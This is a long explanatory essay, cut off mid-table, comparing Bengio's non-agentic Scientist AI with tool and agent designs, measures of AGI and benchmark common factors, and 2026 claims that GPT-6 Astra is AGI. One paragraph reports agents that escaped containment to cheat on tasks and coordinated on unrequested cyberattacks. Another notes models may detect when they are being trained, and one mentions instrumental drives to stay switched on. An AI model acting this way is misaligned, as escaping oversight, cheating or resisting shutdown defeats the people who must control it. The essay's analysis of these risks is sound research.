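Here R is the share of Predictors that are dangerous before training starts, taken at the level of training error where that share is largest, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish the values of R and C, and contextualization is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. The result also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

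The Scientist AI is still in development. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA to train and test the system's core components. In LawZero's experiments, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify the affected sentence perfectly. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained.

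*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the project an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation instead of open-ended agency. Its first use may be to supervise agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as an AI built to watch, judge and block models that organizations already run. If it did this well, companies might feel safer deploying agents and therefore deploy more of them.

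### Tool AI and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in 2012. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He wrote that both can start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps displays the best route, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a general AI could work the same way and that this would be much safer.

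Karnofsky's tool still searches for the best action, whereas Bengio's system only estimates probabilities. This difference matters for the objection in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan may be to let the tool act, since it could be the most capable resource that person has. This can happen even if the tool doesn't want anything. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

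The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People don't want directions for their own sake; they want to arrive. A human who approves each action also limits the speed of the whole process. If the human takes a share h of the original time and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If the human's part of a task takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Branwen therefore expected agents to win wherever companies or armies compete. Companies have recently added tools to their chat models and trained them to finish whole tasks, which supports this prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training models to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their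 developers intended.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. An agent can also choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also doesn't show which kind of system would be more intelligent for the same budget. Language models got much of their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text that they didn't choose, and reinforcement learning then made them much better at long tasks.

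Branwen and Bengio disagree less than the word "agent" suggests. Branwen counts it as an action when a network selects which part of its input to concentrate on. Bengio's design allows such selection, since the Explainer selects statements to examine and the experiment designer selects useful data. They disagree about whether a system needs to act in the outside world by itself to reach the highest levels of intelligence. Scientist AI would be slower wherever experiments have to wait for people, but many scientific experiments take so long anyway that this might matter little.

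Tools also affect the world when people follow their advice. Branwen points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts. A forecast that assumed nobody would read it could send every driver down the same quiet street, so the 2025 safeguard of assuming that nobody will see the answer doesn't suit every question. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor account for the effect of publishing its answer. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. That handles the traffic problem, but somebody has to decide which outcome is better.

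### Breadth from many services

Bengio would remove the goals from one very broad system, whereas K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that breadth could come from many limited systems, which it called "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate a letter and another might design a bridge.

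Drexler's collection of services becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. If nobody has automated bridge inspection yet, that service can build a system to do it. Some services may be agents, but Drexler treats agents as one class of product and doesn't think AI needs them to keep improving. No single service has to be able to do everything or pursue an open-ended goal.

In this proposal, the collection of services is general as a whole, just as Astra and its harness together achieved the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. Under a narrow definition that requires a single general system, no system would qualify, even if the services together could do every job.

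Present-day AI only partly fits Drexler's picture. Companies mostly use the same broad models for translation, coding and research, so breadth has not come mainly from separate specialised systems. But a typical coding agent works like one of Drexler's services, because it receives a task, uses a limited amount of computing and stops. Drexler also warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and said that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

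### Legg and Hutter's definition

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so under this definition it can't be separated from action. An environment is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action, with a total reward of at most 1. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected total reward V in every computable environment, with each environment weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe it.

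Suppose there are only two environments. The first rewards predicting the next symbol in a repeating pattern and takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 2⁻³, or 1/8. The second rewards opening a gate and walking through it. It takes 5 bits to describe, so its weight is 2⁻⁵, or 1/32.

| System | Reward in the pattern environment | Reward in the gate environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 1 | 0 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125 |
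| Actor | 0.6 | 1 | 1/8 × 0.6 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.106 |

The predictor scores higher than the actor, even though it never opens the gate. The formula counts a prediction as an action if the environment rewards it, so a system that only answers questions can still get a good score, though it earns nothing in environments where its answers have no effect. If another programming language could describe the gate environment in 4 bits, the actor's score would rise to 0.1375, above the predictor's.

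The full measure is much harder to use than this example. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test difficult to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to weight those environments.

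The Scientist AI also favours simplicity, but the objection is weaker there because new data can overturn the shorter theory if the tides don't explain the ferry's delays. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a simple environment always keeps its large weight, even if nobody would care about it.

### Why competent agents need to predict

A system that predicts well may be unable to act, but there is a proof that an agent can't be competent at many long tasks without containing a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n subgoals in order. The agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A researcher who sees only its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The estimate P̂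 satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. Handling four times as many subgoals roughly halves the maximum error. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot will press it ten times. The robot can aim for the door to open at most six times or more than six times. A competent robot picks "more than six". If the dividing line moves to seven, it picks "at most seven". The researcher can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.7 without looking inside the robot, which might not represent the number in a form that people would recognise.

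The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see its whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails if an agent can delete the only copy of a file. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to incomplete information and randomness. "General" here means only competence at many goals in one environment, so a warehouse robot could qualify without knowing anything outside its warehouse.

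The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, because a world model doesn't contain a goal. An accurate map of a maze is equally useful for leaving it and for hiding in the middle. Richens and colleagues describe planning as using a world model and a goal to find a policy, while their method uses a policy and a goal to recover the world model. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't reveal anything about how the world works. Prediction becomes necessary when an agent has to complete long sequences of subgoals.

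This gives the single progression some support, since competent agents need a predictive model, which the Scientist AI would also have. But an agent can develop that model while it learns to act, so developers don't have to build a predictor first. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also describes models that predict future observations and actions together. If a robot carries out the predicted actions, the model's predictions become the robot's behaviour, much as a harness turns a chat model's text into action.

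### Steps, subgoals and final goals

People often say that agents "set their own goals" when they mean one of three different things.

| What the system chooses | Example from a coding task | Do current agents choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Which command to run next | Yes |
| Subgoals | Reproduce the fault before trying to fix it | Yes, often |
| Final goals | Whether to work on the program at all | Usually not: the goal comes from a user or developer |

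Only the last is self-direction. Vague instructions blur the boundary. An agent told to fix one failing test has little freedom, but one told to "make the company more successful" may decide for itself what success means. It would still be pursuing someone else's goal, though its choice of subgoals would determine most of what it did.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, and others that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Escaping was a subgoal, since the agents were still trying to complete an assigned task. The coordinated attacks are harder to classify, because they could have been a means to an assigned task or the result of a tendency learned in training.

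Neither explanation requires the agents to have chosen their final goals. Training could give a system a lasting goal that its developers didn't intend and it didn't choose, just as people don't choose to like sugar. Researchers could investigate whether the attack was a subgoal or a final goal by changing the assigned task so that the attack no longer helped. If the agents stopped attacking, the attack was probably a subgoal. If they continued across unrelated tasks, even when it made them less successful, it would look more like a final goal.

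### Does generality bring self-direction?

A system can be general without choosing its own goals. AIXI, the ideal agent from which Legg and Hutter derived their measure, is as general as their definition allows, yet its rewards come from the environment. The agents in the world-model theorem receive their goals as input. Today's models are far broader than those of a few years ago, but they still mostly work on tasks people give them.

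The best argument for a connection between generality and self-direction is that a capable agent with almost any final goal may adopt subgoals such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. This could look much like self-direction and be just as dangerous. But the argument depends on the system already having a goal, so it applies to a general agent and would apply to the Scientist AI only if training or a user gave it one.

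Self-direction doesn't require generality either, so the two properties are logically independent. A toy car could repeatedly pick a random spot in a room and drive there. In a trivial sense it would choose its own destinations, although all it could do is drive across a room.

In practice, generality makes self-direction much easier to add. A developer could ask a broad model which goal is worth pursuing, give the answer to an agent loop, and ask again when the agent finishes. A narrow Go program couldn't give a useful answer. The developer would still have supplied the first instruction, but people's drives also have outside sources, such as evolution and upbringing. Self-direction is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, and a system would have more of it if it could also revise the instruction that made it look for goals.

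Branwen's economic argument is a much weaker reason for developers to take this extra step. Customers will pay for an agent that buys the ferry ticket they want, but few would pay for one that chooses their destination. Scientific research may be the main exception, because choosing a good question is a large part of the work.

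## GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored on human mental abilities: do abilities rise together?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how general AI models are by giving them the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. On their scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

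A single percentage describes a system well if its abilities rise together, because the total gives a good idea of each ability. That would also help explain why generative, agentic and general AI look like levels of one scale. If abilities can rise separately, the total depends heavily on how the scorer divides and combines them.

### Ten kinds of ability

The scores are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's test results correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities, such as touch and movement, and derived ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points.

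| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability or calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve an unfamiliar logic puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
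| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a path through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

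GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in seven domains and equally well in the other three. At least 12 of the 30 extra points came from tasks with images or sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the study couldn't process. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and missed the single point for adaptation, which involves sorting cards by a hidden rule with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

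The domains overlap more than the table shows. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text descriptions. Adam Khoja, one of the definition's 33 authors, and Laura Hiscott therefore suspect that GPT-5 lost its induction points because of poor vision rather than poor logic. If so, one weakness lowered its scores in two domains.

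The definition is a list of well-described tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, and can use better tests as they appear. Without fixed questions, the score is harder to train for, but two assessors might give the same model different marks. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the score, which measures human-level ability, doesn't directly predict how much work AI can automate.

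### Little credit for acting

Nearly every task starts with an instruction, so the score mostly measures what a system can do when asked. One of the few exceptions is in memory storage, where a system has to keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't state whether the ability to perform tasks on request is enough for AGI.

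Planning is worth 1 point out of 100. In the sample task, someone wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik within a 14-day trip, and to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and a travel day counts as a day in both the city left and the city reached. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. GPT-5 got the point for planning, but a model can solve this kind of problem without booking anything or dealing with a cancelled flight.

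By comparison, producing images and short videos is worth 3 points, and so is speaking in a natural voice. A system that could do none of these could score at most 94%, whereas one that couldn't plan could score up to 99%. Bengio, another of the 33 authors, wants to build a system with broad knowledge that only returns probabilities. It would score far below 100%, mostly because it generates too few kinds of output. The fact that it doesn't act would barely lower its score.

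The definition therefore measures generality almost independently of agenticness. The two should still be related in practice, because reasoning and memory help an agent. But none of the ten domains is devoted to a coding agent's ability to work for hours, notice its mistakes and recover from them.

### Memory, and the lack of newer scores

Both models got zero for memory storage because their weights don't change after training. Khoja and Hiscott accept that a model with a long context window can appear to remember, but they call this a "capability contortion" that won't work over weeks or months. They think a real solution may require lasting changes to the weights.

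The sample tasks don't mention weights, though. One is to recall what was on a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A harness that saved the list to a file could supply the answer, just as notes carried GPT-6 Astra's discoveries from one move to the next. Whether that counts as the system's memory or as a workaround for having none depends on whether the system includes the harness. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) describes such memory as still largely external to the model, and places persistent memory in a further stage, "cognitive AI", after generative and agentic AI.

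A system that saves notes doesn't necessarily learn from experience. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), an August newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which AI models play the same long board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well from the start but have improved little or not at all with practice.

The scores in the table are now more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the 2025 figures. Newer models would probably do much better in some domains. For example, Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would earn the adaptation point, since those games also require players to infer hidden rules from feedback. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance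 that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Newer models do have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 162.5. We can't convert these numbers into percentages of AGI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130.

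### One zero, several totals

Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". The AGI score doesn't work that way, because it adds up the ten domains and lets strong ones make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes looking at a whole family of averages. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores as percentages, the average with exponent p is

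AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

The table applies four of these rules to the published domain scores. The last column shows the results if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, a case Fourati also considers.

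| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Under the geometric mean, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, which is clearly wrong. Yet an improvement in one domain would add 54 points to the geometric mean and only 3 to the arithmetic mean. Apart from storage, GPT-5's profile isn't especially uneven, since its other nine domains have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%.

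Fourati's preferred measure is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp.

On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.) A single weakness can lower the score sharply. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score only about 36%, although its arithmetic mean would be 90%.

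To avoid totals of exactly zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends almost entirely on the number chosen. With the published scores, raising the floor for memory storage from 0.0001% to 1% raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39%, though the test is hardly precise enough to distinguish those two memory scores. The AUC score is much less sensitive to the floor and would still be about 22% without one.

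Fourati argues that 24% is also more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and a comparison with a mathematics test would have favoured a much higher figure.

The best argument for a strict average is that some abilities can't replace others. A person who can't form new memories may still converse well and solve puzzles, but would struggle in most jobs, even with a large vocabulary. Every rule still gives 100% to a system with full marks in all ten domains, so the choice of rule affects the measured distance to AGI but not its definition.

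The overall score depends as much on how the domains are divided as on how they are averaged. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, using a list of broad abilities from a 2009 paper by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% in the combined domain, and its geometric mean over nine domains would have been 54% instead of zero.

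### Google DeepMind's profiles

A more basic objection is that categories developed for people may not suit machines. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists already use different tests for children and adults, and that AI may need another range of tests. CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary together among people. A person reads, listens and remembers with the same brain, but a developer can add hearing to a model in one release without changing its memory.

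Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept part of this objection. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI and some AI abilities, such as producing an image directly, to have no human counterpart. They also treat text perception as a separate sense, because a language model receives words as tokens and doesn't have to see or hear them. Their list of ten mental faculties is therefore a practical but provisional account of intelligence.

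Their test protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what share of the people the system outperforms.

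The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall average. This avoids having to choose p, but Burnell and colleagues still describe some profiles as better than others. They consider a score below the human median on any faculty a significant weakness, and they expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations.

Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than scoring above it on any one. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do it. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would. The standard is therefore well above an ordinary person's level, and how far above depends on how strongly abilities rise together in people.

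The DeepMind framework covers action more fully than the AGI score does. Its "generation" faculty covers only the skill of carrying out an action. Deciding what to do belongs to "executive functions", which include planning, setting goals, keeping to them and suppressing habits that conflict with them. An agent that chooses the right button but keeps missing it therefore has a different weakness from one that accurately clicks the wrong button. The ten faculties don't include a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, and Burnell and colleagues want separate tests for these.

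They also prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, since companies rarely disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They admit the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when given a calculator. Including tools can also spoil a test, because a system that looks up the date of a battle online has shown that it can search but not that it knows history.

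This plan has no results yet. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and few good tests exist for attention, learning, social cognition or metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

### Looking for a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this with a single general factor, *g*. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI by checking whether models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

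The usual method is principal component analysis. It first puts all the benchmarks on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of the variance equal to

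(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If scores on five benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of their variance. It explains 60% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, and 90% if every pair has a correlation of 0.875. In tests of human mental abilities, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%.

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and others, which found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, with one by David Ilić that found a single general factor. Ilić and Gilles Gignac later analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

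Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tested the link with agents more directly in 2024. Using about 100 public models, they found that a few components explained nearly all the variation on standard benchmarks. Scores on simpler tests that involved no agents also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, so at least at that time, better text generators were usually better agents.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the common factor had changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. All 28 pairwise correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, averaging 0.82. He then focused on 19 models with complete results on five tests: general exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems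 and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these results.

Some of this is only because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, which is still high.

The "fall" in the paper's title refers to a drop in the variance explained by the first component. That component explained 92% of the variance on the five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, after a period when nearly all of them trained larger models on more data.

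He may be right, but there were only seven models in each period, and several of the tests were becoming too easy. When most models score above 90%, small differences and luck account for more of the variation, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. On a set of four tests, the share fell further to 64% among models released from September 2024, and a possible second factor appeared, but this group had only four models, too few for a significance test. Krakauer found no significant second factor in the cases he could test.

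Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the common factor is removed, so that a model which gains in knowledge tends to lose in coding. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, which forces each model's leftover scores to add up to about zero. If a model is above its expected score on one test, it must be below it on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation between the leftovers about −1/4, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

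After accounting for each model's general level, competition mathematics scores correlated with graduate science scores (0.59), and school arithmetic scores correlated with programming scores (0.53). Models that did unusually well at arithmetic for their level tended to do unusually badly at graduate science (−0.80).

None of the five tests requires a model to act over many steps. Krakauer's data include SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, but only about a fifth of the models had a score on it. The study is good evidence of a common factor in answering questions and writing short programs, but it provides little evidence on whether agentic ability belongs to the same factor.

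### A component for agents, or for Claude

Epoch AI's data include more agent tasks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of its benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. So models' ranks on a mathematics test predict their ranks on a coding test almost as well as they predict their ranks on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to these data. It uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explains about half the variance. All its weights are positive, with similar values for graduate science questions (0.30), a set of games (0.27) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23). Models that are better at answering questions therefore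 tend to be better at agent tasks too.

The second component separates them to some extent. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
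| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will roll in a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A high score on this component means that a model is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level. Anthropic made the five highest-scoring models, led by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI made the five lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 could still be a better agent than an older Claude model, because its general level is much higher.

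This is the best statistical evidence here that agentic ability can vary separately, but it isn't strong. The component is only borderline significant, and filling in missing scores from similar models may make the data look more orderly than they are. Since Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding, the component may also reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities. Even so, if a company can improve its models much more at agent tasks than at mathematics by focusing on those tasks, the two abilities don't have to rise together.

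### What a common factor would show

Two unrelated abilities can produce a strong common factor if scores on both rise over time. Suppose four models come out each year for three years. Their scores in mathematics and computer use are each 5 points above or below that year's average, in all four possible combinations, so the two abilities are uncorrelated within any year. If both averages rise from 20 to 50 to 80, the correlation across all twelve models is 600/625, or 0.96, and the first component explains 98% of the variance.

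Removing the trend over time, as Krakauer did, deals with this problem. But models released in the same month also differ in size and training budget, and companies learn from the same research and train on much of the same text. A larger budget can pay for both better mathematics data and better practice environments for agents, so scores in both areas could rise together even if no common ability links them.

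Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. The large sums companies spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, unless that training also improves performance on other tasks.

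There is some sign that abilities rise together. In its August 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers were unlikely to have trained them on, and that models wrote programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI still considered the reason for the correlations an open question.

Experiments would help more than further correlations. Researchers could train copies of one model only on computer tasks and measure whether they also improve at mathematics, vision and conversation. Large gains in all of these areas would suggest a shared ability. If the copies improved only at using computers, the training would have taught them a separate skill. Training other copies only on mathematics would show whether they also improve at computer tasks.

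Even a deep common factor wouldn't show that generative, agentic and general AI form a progression. It would mean that the same improvement raises all the scores, while a progression requires one kind of ability to come before another. The data also come almost entirely from models that generate text. AlphaGo and Waymo can't be given these tests, so the analysis omits the systems that fit the progression worst. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether a system is permitted to act, so a common factor wouldn't be evidence about autonomy.

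The common factor describes how models differ from one another, while the AGI score compares each model with a person. If every model lacked the same ability, the correlations between their other abilities wouldn't reveal it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so that domain adds nothing to the difference between their scores, even though it accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked.

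## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. Eleven months later, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of NVIDIA both said of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, or probably had. Whether they were right depends largely on what they meant by AGI, which neither specified.

### What Brockman and Huang said

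OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This predicts how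 people will use the term, and it would be hard to disprove because it covers three models.

Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He had already declared AGI in March (Kahn, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* 2026), citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot.

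The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and concluded that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that wording isn't in OpenAI's charter. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and offered no definition.

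Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and the 400,000 chips are future sales. This doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone else.

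Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced the launch's most famous score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term "AGI".

Other assessments were more favourable. Early testers at Latent Space called Astra a fully capable AI engineer after using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. The research firm Forrester argues that AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, and that critics keep moving the standard towards superintelligence.

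### One claim, six approaches

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a procedure for judging claims like these when people don't agree on a definition. The procedure first sorts definitions of AGI by what each one counts as an achievement. It then grades how well each could serve as a public standard, using five criteria, and records who wrote it, who profits from it, who may revise it, who certifies the result and whether outsiders can check that result.

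As a trial, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Approach | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
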